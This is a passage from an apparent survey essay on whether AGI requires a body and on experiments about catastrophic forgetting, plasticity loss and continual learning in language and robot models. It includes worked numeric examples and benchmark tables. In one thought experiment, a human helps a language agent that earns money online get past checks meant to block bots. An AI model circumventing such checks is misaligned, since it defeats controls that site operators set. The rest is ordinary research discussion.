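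Oren Etzioni answered Brooks in 1993 with *Intelligence without Robots*. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but said that operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments there take less money, effort and expertise, and researchers can study planning with incomplete information without first solving vision and movement. This is an early version of the objection that working with robots slows research.

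### The modern arguments for a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) claim in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires a body and that only an embodied system can convincingly demonstrate AGI.

Their argument for the requirement starts from the premise that a general intelligence has to cope with the human world. To plan in that world, it must know what a particular body can do, since a child-sized robot and a truck-sized one can't take the same route. Language can't supply all of this knowledge, because a sentence gives one interpretation of a situation and leaves out most of the assumptions behind it. One of their examples is whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. Any explanation, they say, eventually rests on people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. They conclude that AGI can't emerge without embodiment.

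These premises support the claim that an AI needs more than sentences, but they don't show that it must gather the rest with its own body. A dispatcher who has never driven a lorry can route one under low bridges by using their measured heights. The banana example even counts against the conclusion, because people learn most of what they know about safe food from what others have eaten. Tan and Jaiswal also say that AGI would be much less useful if it couldn't run general-purpose robots. That is true, but it makes a body necessary only if AGI is defined to include physical work.

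Tan and Jaiswal's claim about proof rests on the lack of an agreed test for AGI, which leaves experts to judge. By 2023 language models had passed law exams, but few experts called them AGI. They expected good scores on written tests of common sense to persuade some people, but thought most discerning researchers would wait for a robot that coped with live, uncontrolled situations over a long period. Such a robot would need common sense, perception and planning together. Tan and Jaiswal may be right about how people would react, but their claim is about recognising AGI rather than producing it. If they are right, a purely digital AGI could exist for some time before the doubters accepted it.

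*A call for embodied AI* (2024), by Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues, puts more weight on interaction. It argues that an intelligent agent has a mind, perception and the ability to act, and that a language model supplies only part of the mind. It also argues that a model trained on a fixed collection of text learns which things occur together but not what causes what, and can't look for information it lacks. The paper adds that all known intelligence has developed in bodies, and concludes from these points that embodied AI is the next fundamental step towards AGI.

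The main experimental evidence that advocates of embodiment cite is a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who put pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten controlled the movement while the other was a passenger and saw the same things. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. But both kittens had bodies, and what the passenger lacked was control over what it saw, which a software agent can have.

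Paolo and colleagues count anything that senses, affects and learns from its surroundings as embodied, including a router that adapts to network traffic. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than chatbots are. Their argument is a decent one for learning through interaction, but because they define "body" so broadly, it gives no reason to prefer a robot to a software agent.

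Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, explain how observation and action could support each other. Their System A learns by observation, typically by predicting missing or future parts of its input, as a language model predicts the next word. It learns well from huge datasets, but someone has to choose the data, and it has trouble telling correlation from causation. System B learns by acting and seeing whether it gets closer to a goal, as infants do when they learn to walk. It can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a great many trials, and the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of joints.

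Each system can make up for the other's weakness. System A can compress a camera image into the few facts that matter and predict the result of an action, so System B can plan instead of trying things blindly. System B can collect the observations that are hardest for System A to predict. When a toddler copies another child's use of a toy, the two kinds of learning probably alternate as the toddler watches, tries, fails and watches again.

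Today, engineers decide in advance when a model uses each way of learning. Dupoux and colleagues propose giving that choice to a controller, System M, which would track signals such as prediction error and uncertainty. It would use them to decide when the system should watch, act, plan or replay old memories, and which part should learn from the result. They would keep System M's rules fixed during the system's life and find good ones through simulated evolution, in which an outer process adjusts the starting design, runs each version through a life of learning, and scores the outcome. Each life would provide only one data point, so the process would need millions of simulated lives.

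Something like System M does seem necessary for a system to learn unaided, if observation and action each fall short alone and the system must choose between them. But this doesn't show that the system needs a physical body. The clearest successes that System M's proponents cite for combining the two kinds of learning, such as DeepMind's MuZero, come from games, and their own system would learn in simulation. They also describe the design as a tentative blueprint and think that fully autonomous, broad learning is probably decades away. On that timetable, their programme would speed up AGI only if partial versions produced useful results much earlier, or if ordinary training stalled.

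A team led from the University of Southern California argued in *Neuron* in April 2026 that AI needs both external and internal embodiment to reach human-level generalisation. The paper's preprint, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), defines external embodiment as interaction with a physical or virtual world, and internal embodiment as the continuous monitoring of one's own state, such as noticing hunger or fatigue. The team argues that people use both to understand even simple requests. A dinner guest who hears "Where is the salt?" works out what the speaker wants, where the salt is and how to reach for it. The team reaches its conclusion because current models have no such internal states to draw on.

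Kadambi and colleagues' most concrete evidence is the point-light display, an image of about a dozen dots placed at a person's joints. Even newborns respond to such figures as human. Google's Gemini 2.0 called one a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but failed when the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees. Both models are old, and the newer one improved without a body. The researchers expect more training and better designs to fix such failures, so the test is weak evidence that AI needs a body.

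In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, co-author Marco Iacoboni makes a separate argument about safety, saying that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. But a program on an ordinary server can track its own uncertainty or workload. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, reports that Iacoboni and his colleagues don't think AI has to replicate human neurobiology. Internal embodiment in this sense might not require a body.

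### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), two other researchers at the University of Southern California, give the most direct reply in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings tied to something outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They examine five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties that together satisfy all of them: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience.

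Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. Motivation requires a way to rank some situations above others. People's ratings or a bank balance can provide that ranking, and Ma and Narayanan treat biological survival as just one especially long and difficult goal. Prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics. To understand causality, an agent has to act and see what changes, which requires an environment with consistent rules but not a physical one. Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and improve them, and programs have done both in chess and Go well enough to reach superhuman strength.

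The argument that intelligence doesn't require a body is logically stronger than the argument that it requires grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence and a digital agent can have them all, a body isn't necessary. The argument for grounding also depends on showing that nothing could be intelligent without the properties that require grounding, but this is mostly built into the definition of intelligence.

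The weakest step in the argument is going from understanding causes in a digital environment to general intelligence. Ma and Narayanan say that an agent without a body doesn't need physical intuition, because intelligence means mastery of one's own environment. A Go program meets that standard, but it isn't generally intelligent. AGI has to match people, and a lot of desk work is about physical things. For example, an engineer judges from a drawing whether a bracket will hold, and a nurse on the phone decides whether a fall sounds serious.

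They fall back on the argument that AI can learn physical intuition from images and sound, citing systems that learned concepts such as gravity from visual input. But they call this "extremely inefficient" compared with having a body, and concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way to learn it. So on physical intuition, these opponents of the claim that AGI requires a body accept much of the claim that a body would speed progress.

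In one thought experiment, a language agent operates on the internet and has to earn money. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each line of work earns, and expands the ones that earn most. A cooperative human transfers money, verifies accounts and gets the agent past checks meant to block bots. The agent needs this help mostly because banks and websites insist on dealing with people, so the human makes up for its lack of legal standing more than its lack of a body. The example would not extend to physical work such as plumbing.

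Ma and Narayanan also concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is hard to build. This seems too generous to embodiment. Their own agent uses the internet, which already exists, as do compilers and proof checkers.

### What action teaches, and whether it has to be physical

Supporters of embodiment often treat two claims as one. The first is that an agent can learn things about causes by acting that it can't learn by watching. The second is that the action has to be physical. An invented example supports the first claim. A machine's warning light is on for 10 percent of the hours in a log. The machine stops in 90 percent of those hours and never stops in the others. The light may have a faulty circuit that cuts the power, or overheating may both turn on the light and stop the machine. The log fits both explanations equally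 well, and a longer log of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

An experimenter can find out whether the circuit or overheating is to blame by switching the light on in randomly chosen hours. The machine will stop in about 90 percent of those hours if the circuit is to blame, but in only about 9 percent, its normal rate (0.1 × 0.9), if overheating is. However, an agent doesn't need a body to learn from this kind of experiment. If the machine is a web server and the light is a setting in its software, the agent can run the same test with one command.

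Recorded data can also contain other people's experiments. A model that reads a repair report or watches a video of somebody flicking the switch can learn the answer without acting. But a model limited to a fixed dataset can't choose the next experiment to resolve its own uncertainty.

Physical trials are hard to replace when nobody has recorded the results or knows the rules well enough to simulate them, as with a new alloy that may crack. Even then, an AI doesn't need its own body to run an experiment, because it could send instructions to a technician. A body would help most with skills like gripping a wet plate, which take hundreds of quick attempts with feedback through touch. Those are mainly robot skills, so this is a better argument for using robots to train robots than for using them to reach AGI in cognitive work.

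### The cost of real time

Physical practice is slow. If a robot needs ten seconds to pick up a cup, faster chips won't cut that to one second. The robot also breaks cups and sometimes damages itself. Housework is a milder case of the problem in Patel's examples of elections and court cases, because engineers can't copy a kitchen the way they copy software, or restore it exactly after each attempt.

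The amount of practice per day is easy to work out:

Hours of experience per day = number of learners × hours in use per day × speed relative to real time

All the inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Source | Learners | Hours in use per day | Speed | Hours of experience per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of robots | 100 | 16 | 1 | 1,600 |
| Large robot fleet | 10,000 | 16 | 1 | 160,000 |
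| Simulator | 1,000 | 24 | 10 | 240,000 |
| People wearing cameras | 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 40,000 |

The simulator produces 150 times as much experience as the small group of robots, so an AI would learn more in simulation even if each simulated hour taught it only a hundredth as much as a real one. Accidents add to the simulator's advantage. If a robot damages something once every 200 hours, the small group causes 8 accidents a day and the large fleet 800, while a simulator can restart.

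But an average doesn't show what the simulator gets wrong. If its towels never snag, no number of simulated hours will teach a robot to free a snagged towel. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real conditions the reality gap, and Paolo and colleagues describe it as unresolved despite many attempts to reduce it. Dupoux and colleagues want simulators that are realistic, varied and faster than real time. Speed matters because their plan involves a million simulated lives of 1,000 hours each. Those billion hours would take the invented simulator about 11 years and the 100 robots about 1,700 years.

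Developers can also train robots on video of people at work, which reduces their dependence on slow robots for data. They often collect robot data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. This records exactly which movements the robot made, but Dupoux and colleagues say that it limits how many skills robots can learn and how fast and agile they become. Video is far easier to collect, but it doesn't record motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers, so the robot has to work out which of its own movements would produce the same result. Training on video first has reduced the need for teleoperation but hasn't removed it.

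Simulation and human video both address the speed objection by replacing some of the physical practice that was supposed to make a body valuable. The better they work, the less an AI needs its own body to learn about the physical world. Digital work has an even bigger advantage, because an agent practising on real software faces no reality gap. Robots would speed up progress toward AGI in the cognitive sense only if an hour of physical experience taught something about reasoning or planning that many hours of digital practice, which are easier to get, don't. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

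A large fleet of robots collects data from real physics and records the robots' own movements. In the table, it produces two-thirds as many hours of data as the simulator. Buying 10,000 robots just to collect data would be very expensive, but the data would be almost free if customers paid for the robots' work. But customers will pay only for robots that are already useful, so the first useful models would have to learn mostly from simulation, video and smaller amounts of robot data.

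## Laboratory experiments on why neural networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting does not require a body, so researchers have mostly studied it in networks that classify images, play video games or answer questions.

### How one task overwrites another

Training a neural network involves computing a gradient, which lists how fast the network's error would rise if each weight increased. Each training step then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If engineers train only on a new task, the gradient reflects only that task's error. When an old task depends on the same weights, the step can make the network worse at the old task.

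A hypothetical network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. On task A, it outputs w₁ + w₂, and the correct answer is 2. On task B, it outputs w₁ alone, and the correct answer is 3. The error is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. After learning A, the network trains only on B, subtracting a quarter of the gradient from the weights at each step.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
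|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| One step on B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps on B | 2.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| B learned | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

After one step, the gradient is (2, 2) for A and (−2, 0) for B. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives −4. A small step on B changes A's error by roughly the step size times the negative of this number, so a negative result means that training on B increases A's error. If the result were positive, training on B would reduce A's error, which is how positive backward transfer arises. If the tasks used different weights, the result would be zero and A's error would not change.

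The network could do both tasks perfectly with weights of 3 and −1. Training on B alone never reaches these weights because w₂ doesn't affect B's error and so never changes. The network therefore forgets A because of the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a digit from 1 to 9, in either order, until it knew them thoroughly. Then they taught it the twos, and its forgetting of the ones was "anything but gradual". French contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and forgot the pairs fairly gradually as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

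People can also lose an old skill when they learn a new one, so an AI could match them without perfect retention. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* reports that learning a second movement skill erased the first under some conditions and left it intact under others. The paper suggests that the brain consolidates movement skills, which protects them from later learning.

### Penalties, replay and added capacity

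*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) groups the remedies into three types: penalising changes to important weights, replaying old examples, and giving the network extra capacity for each new task.

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network learns task B, training minimises

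L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ stands for all the weights and θᵢ for one of them. L_B is the error on the new task, and θ*_A,i is the value the weight had when the network finished learning A. The squared difference grows as the weight moves away from that value. Fᵢ, which comes from a quantity called the Fisher information, measures how much the weight matters to A, meaning how steeply A's error climbs as the weight moves. The number λ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

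In the invented network, F is 2 for both weights. With λ = 1, w₁ settles at 2, and the error is 1 on each task. With λ = 3, w₁ settles at 1.5, which cuts the error on A to 0.25 but raises the error on B to 2.25. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, or keeping old skills, and plasticity, or learning new ones. No value of λ leads to the perfect solution of 3 and −1, because the formula penalizes changes to each weight separately, even though lowering w₂ would make up for raising w₁. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted this simplification to limit the computation required. They expected it to cause less trouble in large networks, since a network with many spare weights probably has a good solution to B close to its solution to A.

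*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, creating each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved those tasks better but kept the network from learning new ones properly. Elastic weight consolidation let the network retain the earlier tasks and still learn new ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, repeated the digit tests and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though it makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

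In a harder test, an agent played ten Atari games in turn, sometimes returning to an earlier one. A total score of 10 meant that it played all of them at human level or better. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With elastic weight consolidation, the agent learned several games but still scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

Replay addresses the problem more directly. If training on B includes a stored example of A, the gradient again reflects both errors, and the invented network reaches 3 and −1. The method resembles a theory of memory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, in which the hippocampus quickly records new experiences and replays them to the neocortex. The neocortex learns slowly, so it can fit them in among older knowledge. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes later evidence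 that the hippocampus replays recent patterns in bursts timed to the rhythms of the sleeping cortex, and that this helps transfer memories to the cortex.

Replay usually works well, but the collection of old examples grows with the number of tasks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that replay is awkward for language models, which have to keep the results of several rounds of training. Outsiders who want to train a model further often can't get the original data. *CLaaS* (2026) mentions that the model can write its own practice examples instead. The method in that paper replays experience that a model has gathered in use.

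The simplest remedy for forgetting is to add capacity. An engineer could freeze w₁ and w₂ at 1 and give task B a new weight of 2 to add to w₁. The network would then do B perfectly without changing its performance on A. But it would grow with every new task, and it would need some way to identify which task it was being given.

*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes another early idea for reducing forgetting, which was to train the network beforehand on many items similar to those it would be trained on later. Pretraining does something similar for modern language and robot models, so results from small networks trained from scratch may exaggerate how much these modern models forget.

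### Loss of plasticity

A network can also gradually lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things, whether or not it forgets. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024.

Their main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and paired its 1,000 classes at random. A network might learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses, and so on for thousands of pairs. The researchers trained the network on 1,200 images from each pair, then tested it only on 200 others from that pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score. Networks got up to 88 percent right on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair they did little or no better than a linear network, a far simpler design, although the pairs had not become harder.

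In a second experiment, the network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, five at a time, while still training on all the earlier ones. At each stage the researchers compared it with a new network trained from random weights. The continuing network was more accurate at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. By then it had made 4,000 passes through its growing collection of images, while the new network had made only 200 passes through the full set. With standard methods, starting again can therefore give better results than continuing to train, which supports the common practice of retraining from scratch when a lot of new data arrives.

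The experiment closest to robotics used a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, trained to walk with a standard reinforcement learning method. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. The ant walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt.

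Part of the cause is that some of the network's units die, meaning they output zero for every input. The weights leading into a dead unit then have a gradient of zero, so they stop changing. Over 800 scrambled-digit tasks, up to a quarter of the units died. Weights also grew larger, and many units became duplicates of each other. With Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, about 60 percent of units died.

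Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful units. After each update it recalculates a unit's usefulness u:

new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

When the algorithm replaces a unit, it gives the new unit random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's output. A new unit starts with a usefulness of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced a unit only about once every 200 updates.

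Continual backpropagation prevented the decline in both image experiments. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant learning. A weight penalty alone maintained plasticity over 5,000 ImageNet pairs, so the problem may be fairly easy to fix.

Sutton's remark that the ideas behind this algorithm can cure catastrophic forgetting goes further than these experiments show. The 100-class test kept all the old images in training, and the ImageNet test never went back to earlier pairs. The experiments are good evidence that a network can keep learning, but they don't measure how much it would retain without its old data. It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models. Dohare and colleagues say plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, and they considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive.

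### Staying close to the original model

Some of the most useful recent experiments compare ways of teaching a language model one new skill. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion weights, each on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by imitating supplied answers, and others by on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. The researchers then tested the copies' old abilities on six benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

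With reinforcement learning, the model's scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Copies trained by imitation reached similar scores on the new task but lost a lot of their old ability, and the ones that learned mathematics lost the most. A robot model in simulation showed the same pattern.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how much the model's answers on the new task had shifted. They measured the shift by KL divergence:

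KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y, with p₀ the probability that the original model gives an answer and p the probability after training. Suppose a network sees a handwritten 4 in a task where any even digit counts as correct. These probabilities are invented:

| Answer | Original | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 74% | 1% |
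| 8 | 19% | 24% | 1% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| 3 (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |

Both trained versions of the network are right 99 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning reached that accuracy by strengthening correct answers the network already gave, and the resulting version has a KL divergence of about 0.4 from the original network. The version trained by imitation copied a teacher that labels every even digit 0. This training replaced the network's usual answers, and its KL divergence from the original is about 3.6.

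Shenfeld and colleagues ran a real version of this digit task on a small network. KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent. Penalties on weight changes may therefore limit a rather poor proxy for what causes forgetting.

The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when the researchers worked out which correct labels would require the smallest shift from the original model and trained the network to imitate them, so reinforcement learning wasn't essential to limiting forgetting. In practice, nobody can calculate such labels for an open-ended task, whereas on-policy learning stays close to the original model automatically.

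But on-policy learning only works if the model sometimes produces a good answer on its own. It could improve how a model writes code, but it would hardly ever teach the model a new client's name, because the model would almost never guess it. Reinforcement learning also takes more computation than imitation, though it forgets less, and Shenfeld and colleagues hope to combine the advantages of both.

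It is unclear whether larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues as evidence that they do, while *CLaaS* cites the same study as evidence that forgetting gets worse with size. When Shenfeld and colleagues used imitation to train models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the larger ones started with better general abilities but lost old skills as they learned new ones in much the same way.

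### Changing fewer weights

Facts that a model could never guess need a different approach. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots. Each word fragment the model reads activates only a tiny fraction of them. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, changes only the few hundred slots that a new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It scores each slot as follows:

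score = share of the current lookups that go to the slot × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of general text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. If a new fact uses two slots equally, but 900 of the reference batches use the first slot and 9 use the second, the second scores about 44 times higher. Training therefore doesn't change the slots that hold grammar and common knowledge.

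Researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion weights, then tested the models on a different set of general questions. Scores fell by 89 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71 percent with low-rank adapters, but by only 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the new facts at least as well. Models trained with sparse memory fine-tuning also forgot less when they learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia text. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to models that had already finished pretraining and again found that the models learned quickly and forgot very little.

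These results are impressive for weight updates, but a model could also look up trivia in a database. Lin and colleagues concede this. They say they mainly want agents to get better at work such as programming, where there is often no single fact to look up, but they hadn't tested that.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights for words that rarely appear in the new text. A small change to the training algorithm removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Adding replay raised this to about 80 percent for a Qwen model trained on Korean. The change has to operate during training, because repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5 percent of the loss. The change should help most when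 the new text uses a very different vocabulary, and it would probably do little for a robot learning to fold towels.

### Fast and slow weights

Google's Nested Learning is also inspired by the brain's mixture of fast and slow memory. A standard language model has nothing between its context, which changes with every word, and its frozen weights. Behrouz and colleagues built a prototype called Hope, which fills this gap with blocks of weights that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned. A slower block may still hold it, so the model can partly recover it.

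The researchers first converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights to the Hope design. The models had to sort short texts into categories that were introduced over time, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. On three such datasets, with 70 to 150 categories each, Hope was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and ordinary in-context learning.

In another test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. When an ordinary model learned the languages one after the other, its scores fell almost to the level it reached with pretraining alone. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately.

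Behrouz and colleagues also trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0 on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard transformer, the usual design for language models. But the transformer was better at finding details in its current input, scoring 67 to Hope's 42 on one test. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, say the approach aims to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The experiments on two languages and three sorting tasks are much better evidence that it reduces forgetting than that it prevents it completely.

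### Longer sequences and missing boundaries

Most of these experiments involve far fewer tasks than a person learns in a working life. *RL's Razor* adds one skill to each model, the translation test has two languages, and the Atari agent plays ten games. A method might work over ten tasks and fail over a thousand, as ordinary training did on the ImageNet pairs.

Many experiments also have clear boundaries between tasks. Elastic weight consolidation calculates how important each weight is when the task changes, so something has to detect the change. The Atari agent performed almost as well when it detected changes itself as when the researchers told it which game it was playing, but Atari games look very different from one another. A household robot might move from easy drawers to stiff ones over months, with no clear point at which a new task began. Sparse memory fine-tuning avoids the problem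 because it chooses slots afresh for each batch.

Even perfect retention over a long, unmarked sequence would not show that continual learning speeds progress. The trivia experiment measured whether models kept their old knowledge, but not whether the thousandth fact took less training than the first. Dohare and colleagues' 100-class test is more relevant because it compares an already trained network with one trained from scratch. Under standard training, the already trained network did better for only the first 40 classes.

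## Experiments on robots that learn tasks one after another

Three studies from the spring of 2026 found different amounts of forgetting in robots, but all three results can be right because the robots learned in different ways. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that large VLA models forget almost nothing if they replay some old examples. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) found that such models barely forget even without replay. Zhu and colleagues found that a similar model on physical arms lost most of its early skills without replay.

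### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of this research uses LIBERO, the set of 130 simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. A simulated robot arm receives camera images and a written instruction. For each task, people steered the arm through 50 demonstrations that a model can learn to imitate. Researchers usually train on one of four suites of ten tasks:

| Suite | What changes between tasks | Example |
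|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the right bowl is | Put the bowl next to the ramekin on the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object to pick up | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | What to do with the same objects | Open the middle drawer |
| LIBERO-10, or LIBERO-Long | Scene, objects and goal | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it |

The other 90 tasks are short, and Liu and colleagues used them for pretraining. They designed the first three suites to separate knowledge of facts from knowledge of how to do things. For example, a robot that can no longer fetch juice from a fridge may have forgotten where the juice is or how to open the door.

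Liu and colleagues tested fairly small networks, which forgot a lot even with replay. One of their transformer designs lost 27 to 43 percentage points on the Spatial, Object and Long task suites. The robot generally learned new tasks less well with methods designed to prevent forgetting than with plain sequential training. Pretraining on the 90 short tasks sometimes hurt later learning too, but those tasks provide very little data compared with what a modern VLA model learns from.

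### Large models with replay

In the paper on surprising resistance, Huihan Liu's team compared two VLA models, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with three small networks. All five learned each suite's tasks in order by imitating demonstrations. After each task, the researchers stored 1,000 frames, up to 20 percent of the task's data. Each frame paired what the robot sensed with the movement it should make. Half of the examples in later training came from these stored frames.

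The table gives averages over the four suites. "Points lost" is LIBERO's version of negative backward transfer, so a negative number means old skills improved.

| Model | Weights | Success rate (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3 billion | 76.8 | −1.6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 91.9 | 2.7 |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | 26 million | 69.6 | 12.7 |
| BC-Transformer | 15 million | 58.5 | 24.5 |
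| BC-ViT | 15 million | 50.8 | 19.3 |

The resistance disappears without replay. The team also tried plain sequential training and elastic weight consolidation ("weight penalty" in the table):

| Model | Method | Object: success (%) | Object: points lost | LIBERO-10: success (%) | LIBERO-10: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Sequential | 91.0 | 69.6 | 64.4 | 56.2 |
| π0 | Weight penalty | 91.0 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 54.3 |
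| π0 | Replay | 89.8 | −0.7 | 58.6 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Sequential | 96.4 | 75.2 | 85.2 | 75.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Weight penalty | 82.6 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 72.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Replay | 96.2 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 8.2 |

The success rates here evidently describe performance on each task just after training on it, since a model that loses 70 points on its old tasks could hardly average 91 percent at the end. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. Large pretrained models forget severely when they learn by imitation alone, but they need much less replay than small networks do. The next table shows how many points each model lost with smaller replay stores, averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

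| Model | 10 frames per task | 100 frames | 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 75 | 18 | 2 |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | 78 | 52 | 10 |
| BC-Transformer | 71 | 46 | 26 |
| BC-ViT | 60 | 49 | 19 |

With 100 frames, about 2 percent of the data, the VLA models kept most of their skills, while the small networks' success rates fell by about 50 percentage points. With 10 frames, every model forgot badly. The measure of forgetting also understates the VLA models' advantage because it counts points lost. A robot that forgets everything loses 90 points if it started at 90 percent, but only 40 if it started at 40 percent.

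Pretraining explains part of the large models' advantage. Huihan Liu's team trained a copy of π0 from random weights, and with 1,000 frames per task it forgot nothing either. But it had learned less to begin with, averaging only 65.5 percent success on three suites, compared with 86.3 percent for the fully pretrained version. With only 10 frames per task, the pretrained version retained more. Size also seems to help. Among versions of π0 trained from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points, while the largest gained 5.

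The comparison between large and small models is imperfect because the small networks updated nearly all their weights, while GR00T updated only the part that produces movements and π0 mostly used low-rank adapters. Updating fewer weights isn't enough by itself to prevent forgetting, though, since both VLA models forgot severely without replay.

Some skills that seemed lost were also easy to recover. The team took the vision and language part of a π0 model that had since been trained on another task, and retrained the model on the old task. It regained its previous best performance after 6 to 11 percent of the original training steps, while BC-Transformer needed 33 to 187 percent. However, the retraining used all of the old task's demonstrations, so someone would have to keep them and notice that the robot needed them. Quick recovery would therefore help a robot that can be taken out of service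 for retraining more than one that needs the old skill immediately.

### Learning from practice without replay

Hu and colleagues stored no examples from earlier tasks in their main experiments. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a large pretrained model with 7 billion weights, using low-rank adapters and on-policy reinforcement learning, which changes a model's behaviour less than imitation does. The model made attempts at each task in groups of eight, and its only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded.

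The researchers trained the model on five tasks from a suite of ten, one after another, and kept the other five for testing. They compared it with a copy trained on the same five tasks together. All figures except the points lost are success rates in percent.

| Suite | Before training | After sequential training | After joint training | Points lost in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 0.3 |
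| Object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 1.0 |
| Long | 83.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 | −2.4 |

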